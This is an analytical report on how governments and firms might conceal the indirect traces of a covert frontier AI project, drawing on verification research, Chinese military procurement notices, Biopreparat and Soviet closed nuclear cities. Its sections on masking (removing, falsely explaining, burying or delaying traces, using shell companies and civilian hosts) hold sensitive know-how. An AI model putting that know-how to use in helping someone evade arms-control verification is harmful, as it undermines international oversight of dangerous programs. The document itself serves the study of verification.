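# How states and firms can hide the indirect signs of frontier AI development

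## The traces an AI project leaves and what it means to hide them

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level of their time. Building such a system takes industrial-scale computing hardware, specialist staff, training data, money and months of research, all of which leave traces. Data centers appear on satellite images, hiring drives on job boards, and chip shipments in customs records. Researchers and governments use these traces to estimate who is building what, and they would rely on them more if states agreed to limit AI development and one of them wanted to cheat.

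Indirect indicators are signs of AI development other than the computing hardware and its site, such as hiring, spending, publications and data purchases. The sponsor of a covert project (one whose existence or purpose the sponsor conceals) may try to mask these indicators, that is, remove, disguise or dilute them so that outsiders cannot tie them to the project. How well masking can work depends on the indicator and on who is looking for it.

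### What goes in and what it leaves behind

Sastry, Heim and colleagues name three technical inputs to AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Compute is the computing capacity developers use to train, test and run their systems. Algorithms are the procedures that determine how a model works and how it learns. Data is the material it learns from. Developers also need people with the expertise to combine these inputs, and money to pay for it all.

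Compute leaves the largest trace. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s (Nvidia chips commonly used as a yardstick for AI hardware) draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Such a cluster needs a large building, a grid connection, permits and a hardware order that very few suppliers can fill.

Work on algorithms leaves traces in papers, released code and conference talks. Developers were publishing less even before anyone needed to hide a covert project. Sastry and colleagues contrast what OpenAI published about its 2019 language model, GPT-2, with what it published about GPT-4 in 2023, and they expected frontier developers to grow more guarded. Because commercial secrecy is so common, a laboratory's silence about its methods is weak evidence of a covert project.

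Acquiring data for an AI model leaves traces such as licensing deals, web traffic from programs that copy pages in bulk, and contracts with firms that pay people to label examples or grade a model's answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the labeling market in 2023, much of it in lower-wage countries.

An AI project's staffing leaves traces in job postings, professional profiles and the names on papers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, counted the contributors listed in developers' technical reports: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists probably omit others who would know something about the projects, such as the builders of the data centers. The numbers could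 also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Spending leaves records in budgets, accounts and bank transfers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimates that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or 2 percent of US GDP. A covert project might need only a small fraction of that, but even 1 percent would be $6.7 billion.

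Sastry and colleagues rated each input by how detectable it is, while Baker and colleagues rated how specific it is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up.

| Input | Detectability (Sastry and colleagues) | Specialization (Baker and colleagues) | Physical footprint (Baker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | Relatively specialized | Relatively large |
| Algorithms | Low | Relatively specialized | Small |
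| Data | Low | Somewhat specialized | Small |
| People | Medium | Somewhat specialized | Medium |

These are judgments rather than measurements, and the two sets are not independent, since Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage worked on both papers. People rank second to hardware in these judgments, both in detectability and in physical footprint. That would make staff the most promising indirect trace, at least before anyone tries to hide it.

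### Why governance proposals rest on compute

Proposals for governing AI start from compute partly because it is detectable, and Sastry and colleagues give three other reasons. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once, whereas anyone who has downloaded a paper or a dataset can copy it for almost nothing. Chips, unlike researchers, also come in countable units of known performance. Finally, few firms make them. In Sastry and colleagues' figures, which date from 2020 to 2023, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for chips at 10 nanometers and below, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC relied on, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors.

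*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward rather than hoping to find secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

Sastry and colleagues concede that they are biased toward finding compute important because they looked only at deep learning, the branch of AI that uses the most compute. This bias does little harm here, since frontier developers all work in deep learning, and the argument's other gaps matter more.

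Finding a data center does not show who uses it. Most large data centers run ordinary business computing, and AI developers often rent their chips from a cloud provider. Epoch AI, a research organization that maps data centers from open sources, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even after a perfect analysis of a site "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". It also expects to miss some sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

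Developers may also escape detection if they can train one model across many small sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that they can, with little loss of efficiency. They chose this assumption because it is pessimistic, but they also cite published demonstrations, including Google's training of a Gemini model across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a training run that no group could manage alone. Better algorithms also allow smaller sites, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

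Observers want indirect indicators to fill these gaps. A payroll or a data contract can show who uses a building and for what, which an image of its roof cannot. One forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes monitoring company registers, shipments, permits, power use and job postings together, much as banks watch for money laundering, though its author calls the idea very raw. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that analysts cannot rely on permits and company publications alone, and it treats satellite images as an independent check.

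Baker and colleagues are less enthusiastic about open sources. They class them as supplements, along with satellite images and financial audits, because they think such methods cover too little or that a determined state could get around them. In favor of supplements, they add that evading them creates witnesses. A state that put a data center under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few firms with experience of such work, and that firm's employees could talk.

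An input that is hard to govern can still be useful evidence that a project exists. Part of the case for focusing on compute is that regulators can withhold it. They cannot withhold an algorithm that is already public, and civil liberties rightly limit what governments may do to researchers. But an observer can detect a project without controlling any of its inputs.

### Who is looking

Whether a trace counts as hidden depends on the observer. An open-source observer, such as Epoch AI, uses only information that the public can lawfully obtain, including commercial satellite images, job postings and company filings. It has no power to demand payroll records.

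An intelligence service can collect information remotely, through means such as spy satellites and intercepted signals (national technical means), and from people, through agents, defectors, whistleblowers and interviews (human intelligence). It can also use records that other parts of its government hold. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses "national technical means" more broadly, to include customs data, energy data, whistleblowers and financial intelligence, because a state can use all of them without the suspect's consent. As a precedent for financial intelligence, the paper cites a bank's report of suspicious activity in the early 2010s, which led US investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

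A treaty inspector works with consent. Harack and colleagues call this cooperative verification, in which one state tries to show that it is complying and another checks. Wasil and colleagues imagine inspectors who visit data centers and chip factories, interview developers and read training records. Such inspectors exist only in proposals for AI so far, but their access would be valuable. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about an undeclared cluster, including researchers, construction crews, maintenance and security staff, equipment suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff.

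When an employer fills a vacancy without advertising it, open-source observers lose that trace completely. An intelligence service may still intercept the new employee's messages or recruit a colleague. An inspector could ask for the staff list, but only at a site the agreement covers, and only after somebody suspects that site. In the nuclear field, governments often seem to be the first to suspect a site. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has frequently learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

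### Four forms of masking

Masking takes four forms, and a person who buys a surprise present for a spouse might use any of them.

An AI project can recruit by word of mouth to remove the trace that job advertisements would leave, just as a buyer can pay in cash to keep a purchase off a joint bank statement. Removal fails if another record of the same event survives, and most transactions produce records on both sides.

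The buyer can explain the trace falsely, for example by saying that the parcel contains printer paper. An observer can still see the evidence but has to judge whether the explanation is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations.

The third form of hiding is to bury a trace in a larger amount of ordinary activity. A few dozen AI specialists are hard to pick out among the thousands of engineers a large firm hires each year. Wasil and colleagues mention a data center inside a power plant, where people expect heavy flows of electricity. An observer can detect the buried activity only with a good idea of what the normal activity looks like.

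Finally, the buyer can delay the trace by asking the shop to charge the card next month, so that the spouse sees the payment only after the birthday. A developer that publishes its results two years late similarly delays a trace. Delay can be enough because observers need early warning, which Wasil and colleagues define as warning before a state has gained any meaningful advantage from the violation.

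Wasil and colleagues also match evasion techniques to detection methods: shell companies against financial intelligence, small and secretive organizations against whistleblowers, and older or home-made chips against customs data. Their table shows that people have thought of these techniques, but it has no evidence on how often they work, which has to come from real cases.

The traces a sponsor has to hide also depend on its aim. To hide that a project exists at all, the sponsor has to deal with every trace, since one credible leak would reveal it. A sponsor who wants to hide only the project's purpose, scale or source of money can leave many traces visible. The owner of a building beside a highway may describe it as a commercial cloud facility. A government may admit to an AI program but understate its size by a factor of ten, or a ministry may fund a laboratory that carries a private company's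 name.

This second kind of secrecy is easier with AI than it was with older arms. Harack and colleagues note that the naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no cooperative inspection, because states thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup from each other. A battleship also has little use outside war, while a hall full of AI chips looks much the same from outside whether it serves a shopping site, a chatbot or a military program.

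### What a missing signal is worth

Suppose an observer has looked for a sign of a covert project and found nothing. How far should this lower the suspicion? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let p be the probability of a project before the search, and let d be the chance that the signal shows if the project is real. Ignore false alarms for the moment, so that the signal never shows without a project. Then

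P(project | no signal) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p = 10% and a signal would show in 60% of real projects (d = 60%), an empty search lowers the suspicion from 10% to 0.04 / 0.94, or 4.3%. If masking lowers d to 10%, the same empty search lowers the suspicion only to 0.09 / 0.99, or 9.1%.

The likelihood ratio summarizes this in one number. It is the probability of the evidence if a covert project exists divided by its probability if none exists, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Without masking, silence has a probability of 0.4 if there is a project and 1 if there is none, so the ratio is 0.4. With masking, the ratio is 0.9. The most a sponsor can achieve by suppressing this signal is a ratio of 1, at which the observer learns nothing from the search.

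The observer rarely knows which value of d applies. Someone who sees no signs and assumes 60% when the true figure is 10% will put the probability that a project exists at 4.3%, when it should be 9.1%. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance of masking should average the two rates to 35%, which gives a probability of 6.7%.

Burying relies on false alarms, which the calculation has so far ignored. Suppose the signal still shows in 60% of real projects but also in 20% of cases where there is no project. Seeing it then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of a project from 10% to 25%. If the signal shows in half of the cases without a project, the ratio falls to 1.2 and seeing it raises the probability only to about 12%. In this second case, the sponsor has put the work where such signals are common, without suppressing the signal itself.

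## Military work inside civilian institutions

A defense ministry can hide an AI program among the ordinary activities of a university or technology company. The host is a real institution that mostly does the work it says it does.

### How a civilian host hides a program

A ministry that wants to hide from other countries its work on an AI system for finding targets in aerial images could share a laboratory with a university. Military researchers would work in the university's building and run their programs on its computers. The university would order the chips and pay most of the salaries, so supplier records and job postings would carry its name.

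The ministry also needs people to direct the work. A professor can hold a second post as a defense adviser while his papers and public profile show only his academic one. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a Soviet biochemist, ran a laboratory and belonged to the Academy of Sciences. He also advised the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) and the commission in charge of the arms industry (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). An observer who knew only about his academic posts would have taken him for a civilian scientist.

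A civilian science fund can pay for research on recognizing small objects in photographs, and the air force can later use the results. The grant record accurately lists a civilian funder, a civilian laboratory and a harmless topic. The researchers may not know who will use their work.

Finally, the ministry may not need a laboratory if it can use a commercial model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can then run a copy on their own hardware without the developer finding out. The ministry then has very little of a program to hide. The developer's staff and data center may be visible, but they don't reveal the military user.

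When military and civilian researchers share a laboratory, the civilians can become witnesses. The sponsor can reduce this risk by telling most of them a partial or false story, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons scientists.

### China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and personnel. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms manufacturers to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defense program. Xi also wants civilian laboratories and firms to help the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

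The Communist Party created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development in 2017, headed by Xi. Much of the work falls to older institutions. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, work closely with the PLA. Their defense ties are well known, so these universities are poor places to hide the existence of military research, though they can still hide its content.

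Private firms respond mostly to incentives. According to McFaul and colleagues, registered military suppliers receive subsidies and improve their reputation, and a firm that wins a public contract may later be invited to bid for more profitable non-public ones. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also mentions tax incentives. Firms have legal duties as well. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, though it does not oblige every AI company to work on weapons.

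In recent years, officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues do not know why, but they think the policy's aims have stayed the same. A drop in public mentions may therefore not reflect a change in the policy.

It is less clear how well fusion works. Private firms have historically faced steep, often insurmountable barriers to winning Chinese defense contracts, and a decade of reforms has had mixed success. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed 59 articles that Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of these writers worried that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. They may have had reason to stress the shortfall, since it supports a case for more funding, but their concern still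 suggests that fusion was not working smoothly.

### What Chinese procurement notices show

Researchers at CSET have since used public requests for proposal and award notices to study what the PLA buys and from whom. A request for proposal describes what a PLA unit wants, and an award notice names the company or institute that won the contract.

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices, then used language models to extract the bidders, winners and prices, and checked a subset by hand. They counted a notice as AI-related if the purchase supported the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. This broad definition includes logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models.

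At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. The study concentrated on the 338 that won two or more. Among these 338, it classified companies that reported state ownership as state-owned enterprises and those that reported none as "nontraditional vendors". The 243 nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

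| Type of winner | Total contract value | Average contract | Share of recorded bids won |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

The old suppliers still received about 63 percent of the money in this group, counting only contracts with a published price. The similar success rates suggest that newcomers can compete, but the notices list only the three most competitive bids for each contract, so they leave out many losing bidders.

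The sample probably also makes the market look more open than it is. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, explain that the PLA publishes its requests especially to attract vendors it has not worked with before. If so, newcomers will be more common in public notices than in military purchasing as a whole. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that fusion policy caused the pattern they found.

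The top nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, also shows how much the classification depends on the labels used. It won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organizations to which controlled exports need a license. iFlytek then sold its shares, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital still counts as nontraditional because it reports no state ownership.

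Research institutions won 423 contracts, and about half went to institutions outside both the Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research organization. The Academy's affiliates won 92. One affiliate, the Institute of Automation, was contracted to develop algorithms for distinguishing magnetic anomaly signals. Geologists use these signals to look for ore and navies use them to look for submarines, so an outsider who hadn't seen the contract notice could easily have mistaken the work for civilian science.

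Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

The PLA also asks for commercial models by name, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026), published by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. In August 2025, one unit requested a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

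Hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 were for advanced US-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to support research with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen model. A July 2025 request was for a server with Nvidia H20s. A year earlier, a unit had requested 10 million core hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, which would have let it use controlled hardware through an intermediary.

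Some PLA units evidently want US chips, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. Many other requests allow only domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of US chips.

These orders are also tiny by frontier AI standards. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s could not have trained a frontier model with them; the cluster that Sastry and colleagues used as an example had 20,000. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's commercial laboratories, not its government, develop the country's most capable models. Their evidence is much more consistent with a military that adapts finished civilian models than with one that has a hidden frontier laboratory.

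Procurement notices are unlikely to reveal such a laboratory, however. CSET's documents include nothing classified, and the awards that list a price total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars on its military each year. More than a quarter of the award notices list no price. Some titles give almost no detail about the work. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Suppliers may never have delivered the requested goods, and the products covered by awards may not have worked or been used by soldiers.

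Outsiders also cannot easily check the findings. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. If a public contract leads to secret ones, the firm's later, more interesting work is missing from the public record.

### Biopreparat

From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons program inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organization. Zilinskas writes that a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered Biopreparat's creation. In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. This civilian drive gave the weapons institutes a plausible reason to hire microbiologists and build production plants.

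Accounts of Biopreparat's size differ slightly. Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, writes in *Biohazard* of more than 40 sites. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) give about 45. In the Frontline television interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, a former British defense intelligence officer, describes about 50 establishments, with tens of thousands of workers over 25 years. Some of these establishments were fronts that did legitimate work, and others built equipment for the rest so that the network did not have to buy everything from outside.

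The University of Maryland's slides describe a layered cover story. Local people heard that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15 percent of its work. Insiders heard a second story, that the institute developed defenses against biological weapons. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus research institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

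The other 4,170 may not have been fooled. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only someone very inexperienced could have failed to understand what the work was for. But suspecting the truth did not give staff documents to prove it, and the KGB kept two departments in each institute to control records and communications.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, was himself recruited for what he thought was civilian work. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), the defense ministry offered him a biotechnology laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists to recruit. Officially, the laboratory was to work on vaccines and crop protection, and he discovered its real purpose only after it was running.

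Western intelligence services suspected that something was wrong before they heard from Pasechnik. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak struck Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, but US analysts quickly dismissed that explanation, according to documents at the National Security Archive. The Defense Intelligence Agency published the US government's suspicions in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986). Davis says that by the mid to late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed that a substantial secret program existed. However, they knew only "the bones", and many academics were skeptical.

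Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) and most other accounts date his defection to late October, though Zilinskas gives March. Pasechnik described the network's size and its research on genetically engineered pathogens. The program's strategic nature struck Davis first, as it included plague and smallpox for use against large civilian populations. The civilian cover had hidden the program's size and purpose for years, though not its existence.

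The defection also gave governments enough confidence to act. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow. In August the Soviet foreign minister still denied that his country had biological weapons, but negotiations led to visits to four officially civilian sites in January 1991. The hosts had cleaned up beforehand. At one site the inspectors found a steel test chamber with heavy dents in its door, which they believed came from explosive tests, though their hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

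Davis also explains that a civilian host is useful during an inspection because it can say the work is commercial and then refuse to show it to inspectors, citing commercial secrecy. Even so, Hoffman writes, the visitors left more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992.

Biopreparat is strong evidence that a state can keep a very large weapons program inside civilian institutions for well over a decade. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because a large AI cluster needs tens of megawatts of electricity and a biological institute does not. A civilian host can explain why such a cluster exists but cannot hide it. The Soviet case also does not show that China has a similar program. Biopreparat's institutes hid their military customer, whereas the PLA's suppliers in CSET's data won their contracts in public tenders.

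### What a military link is worth to an observer

If any civilian laboratory could host a covert project, starting the search with those that have military ties helps less the more common such ties are. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1 percent of a country's AI laboratories host a covert project and that 90 percent of these hosts have a visible link to the armed forces. If only 5 percent of the other laboratories have such a link, it has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability of a covert project from 1 percent to about 15 percent. If 60 percent of the others have one, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 1.5 percent.

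Military-civil fusion pushes a country toward the second situation, whether or not anyone intends it as camouflage. It is now ordinary for a translation company to sell software to the army, or for a university to win a small contract for drone simulation. CSET's list of 1,560 contract winners is useful for studying what the PLA buys, but it would be a poor list of suspects. The real host might also be missing from it, because a sponsor that cares about secrecy can pick a laboratory with no public military contracts.

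Observers learn more from things an ordinary civilian institution would have no reason to have. The 1991 inspectors noticed guns on the guardroom wall at an immunology institute, and vaccine research could not explain the dents in the test chamber's door. An AI equivalent might be a small speech-recognition company with a computing bill many times larger than its sales could support. But the inspectors knew which four sites to ask for, and much of what they knew about those sites came from Pasechnik.

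Suspecting every host also has drawbacks. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions. They argue that the United States should judge these organizations case by case, to restrict the PLA's access to technology without ending harmless research partnerships. Judging each one takes far more work than checking its name against a list of known defense institutes.

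## Closed cities and numbered institutes in Soviet and Chinese defense science

Biopreparat hid weapons scientists among civilians, while the Soviet nuclear program relied more on isolation. It settled many of its scientists and workers and their families in closed cities that did not appear on Soviet maps and that outsiders needed permission to enter. China also built much of its nuclear industry in remote places and used numbers as the plants' names.

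### Ten cities left off the map

The Soviet Union founded ten closed nuclear cities between 1946 and 1957, most of them in the Urals and western Siberia, according to Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. In unclassified papers, officials called each city by the name of a nearby town plus a number. Sarov, the first center for designing nuclear warheads, was Arzamas-16, though Arzamas itself was an ordinary town some distance away. Snezhinsk, the second design center, went through three such names: Kasli-2, Chelyabinsk-50 and, from 1966, Chelyabinsk-70. The CIA had its own names for the cities, mostly those of nearby places. Bukharin matches them up:

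| Present name | Soviet name | CIA name | Founded | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | Sarova | 1946 | Warhead design and assembly |
| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | Verkh-Neivinsk | 1946 | Enriched uranium |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-65 | Kyshtym | 1947 | Plutonium |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | Nizhnaya Tura | 1947 | Enriched uranium, later warhead assembly |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | Tomsk | 1949 | Plutonium and enriched uranium |
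| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | Kasli | 1957 | Warhead design |

Some of these cities were large. Tomsk-7 had 100,000 residents, according to Russian Life (1996), and all their mail went to a single postal box. Snezhinsk had about 49,000 residents at the 2010 census. Russia still had 38 closed cities of all kinds in 2019, according to *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021).

Siddiqi argues that the closed cities copied the isolation and evasive language of the Gulag, Stalin's network of prison camps. Gulag prisoners also built the cities, and more than 20,000 of them were at Ozersk alone in late 1947. To stop the prisoners from talking, the security police (later the KGB) chose only those with years left to serve. When the prisoners finished building, the police moved them to the remote camps at Vorkuta, and after their release sent them to distant regions. Bukharin quotes a journalist's account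 that prisoners came to see assignment to nuclear construction as a death sentence.

The scientists and workers who followed lived in more comfort but also had little freedom at first. New residents signed an agreement not to reveal the city's location, or even the names of nearby rivers and lakes. Censors read residents' mail, and residents could not make personal calls outside the city. They could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. By 1954 directors could let selected workers out for vacations, but anyone willing to spend the vacation inside received a bonus of half a month's pay. In 1957 all residents finally got passes to leave for a day whenever they liked.

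Privileges made this life more attractive. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) mentions high-quality consumer goods, the best schooling for children and coveted medals, and the Nuclear Museum adds better housing, food and health care. The system depended on money from Moscow, which ran short in the 1990s. In 1998 the United States and Russia began a program to create other jobs for weapons scientists in the closed cities. The US government's audit office, the GAO, reviewed the program in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001).

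German and Austrian specialists joined the Soviet program after the Second World War, and most eventually went home. Officials kept the Germans away from direct weapons work and imposed a two-year cooling-off period before repatriation. Even so, Bukharin writes, the German scientists gave Western governments much of their first information about the program's sites, staff and technical direction.

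### Institutes known as post-office boxes

Many research institutes stayed in Moscow, Leningrad and other open cities, where the state could not fence off the whole population, so it hid the institutes' work behind numbers. Cooper, Dexter and Harrison (1999), in *The numbered factories and other establishments of the Soviet defence industry, 1927–67*, trace the system to 1927, when the government numbered its main defense factories from 1 to 56. Before the Second World War, newspapers could print a factory's number if they left out its name and location. From about the end of the 1940s they could no longer print the number, and each establishment also received a post-office box. People came to call the institutes "post-office boxes".

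A missile factory in Dnepropetrovsk was called Factory 586, but its address was Box 186 and its design bureau used Box 203. Around 1967 the KGB introduced new classified codes, each with one letter and four digits. Many institutes then took bland public names. One microelectronics laboratory was called the Leningrad Design Bureau in public and Box G-4783 in secret papers. In 1989 the government decided to go back to real names, but the old box numbers remained in use until January 1991.

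Soviet factory numbers were a poor guide to how many factories existed. The highest was 1,127, which would normally suggest at least that many factories, but Cooper and colleagues could trace only 607 numbers and believe that officials left many unused. Some numbers also moved to new sites. Moscow's aircraft factory No. 1 kept its number when it was evacuated to Kuibyshev during the war, and any military work that continued at a site vacated in this way got a new number.

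But numbers can also reveal connections that people want to hide. CIA officers re-sorted the Moscow telephone directory by number instead of by name. Marcquenski recalls in *Name for Your Number* that they could then list officials and offices in the nuclear program by finding the subscribers who shared a particular number.

### China's numbered plants

China founded its nuclear weapons institute in 1958 under the uninformatively named Second Ministry of Machine Building. The institute, later known as the Ninth Academy, began in Beijing and moved its main work to a high grassland in Qinghai province, where its factory was called Plant 221. Plant 504 in Lanzhou enriched uranium, and Plant 404, in the Gansu desert, made plutonium.

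From 1964 the Chinese government built much more of its defense industry inland, in a largely secret campaign called the Third Front that covered 13 provinces and autonomous regions. Planners favored scattered sites in the mountains because they feared American air raids and a Soviet invasion. They mainly wanted the factories to survive a war, but the mountain sites also kept them away from foreign visitors.

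The Ninth Academy joined the move inland from around 1970, leaving Qinghai for the mountains of Sichuan. In the 1980s it began to gather its scattered institutes at a new site in Mianyang, also in Sichuan. It is now called the China Academy of Engineering Physics and has a public website, but its name still does not mention nuclear weapons.

### A photograph of a control room

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, found a photograph in *Ogonyok*, a Soviet picture magazine. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which engineers ran the Urals power grid. A large diagram on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture left out the edges of the diagram. *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article by Reeves's colleague Lowenhaupt that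 the CIA classified as secret in 1967 and released in 1994, describes what Reeves did with the photograph.

Reeves wanted to know how much electricity reached three closed sites that the CIA already linked to nuclear work: the plutonium complex at Ozersk, the enrichment plant at Novouralsk and an unidentified complex at Lesnoy. The Novouralsk plant used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers and uses a great deal of electricity. Knowing roughly how much electricity the plant received would therefore help the CIA estimate how much uranium it produced.

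Reeves first identified a long rectangle at the lower left of the diagram as the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm, because he recognized the pattern of its lines from a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had also reported two new 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to South Substation, which served Sverdlovsk. There they met a line from the South Urals power station that ran through Chelyabinsk and Kamensk. By following these lines across the diagram, Reeves could name four more rectangles.

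He then checked the names against what he knew about the stations. The rectangle he took for South Urals seemed to have eight generator symbols, and a British delegation had seen eight generators there in 1957. Another rectangle seemed to have five, the number the delegation had seen at the Mid-Urals station. These matches supported his reading of the symbols and gave him the layout of the board, which covered the whole region with north on the left and showed mostly 110- and 220-kilovolt lines.

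Reeves spent another five months filling in the rest and working out what it meant. He used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He inferred the likely positions of the three nuclear sites from large substations that no city needed.

The technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from the power station near Lesnoy to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one reaching South Substation from the north. A Soviet book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals gave the first line's length as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from the power station and reached Novouralsk, not Sverdlovsk. Both lines ran to the enrichment plant there, and only one continued to South Substation. Photographs from a reconnaissance balloon later showed that the route bypassed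 the industrial town of Nizhny Tagil. The power station existed only to supply the two nuclear sites.

Once Reeves knew the lines and the stations that fed them, he could calculate the flow of power. In April 1959 he estimated that Novouralsk received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. He put the plutonium reactor at Ozersk at 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, and Lesnoy at up to 100 megawatts.

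Three months later, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Novouralsk and Lesnoy. Reeves's figure for Novouralsk was only about 10 percent higher than an estimate made from the photographs, though this was a weaker test than a meter reading would have been. The photographs also showed that he was right about the substations at Lesnoy. Clouds covered Ozersk, so the flight could not test his estimate for the reactor, and in 1961 the CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* still listed that area for further study.

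Reeves had two advantages. The enrichment plant used around a seventh of the Urals' capacity, which the CIA study put at about 6,500 megawatts, so it was hard to miss in the regional total. His agency also already suspected the sites he was measuring. He could not tell from the photograph what happened at Lesnoy, and the United States learned only later that workers there built and stored nuclear weapons.

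Lowenhaupt thought the censor "knew his business", and the taped-over names slowed Reeves down. But a censor who judged each article separately could not easily foresee what someone would learn by combining a hundred of them.

### What isolation hid

According to Bukharin, by 1965 US intelligence had found all the Soviet plants that made uranium and plutonium for bombs, along with the Sarov design center and several warhead factories. Putting up fences and leaving sites off maps could not hide buildings of that size from spy planes and satellites.

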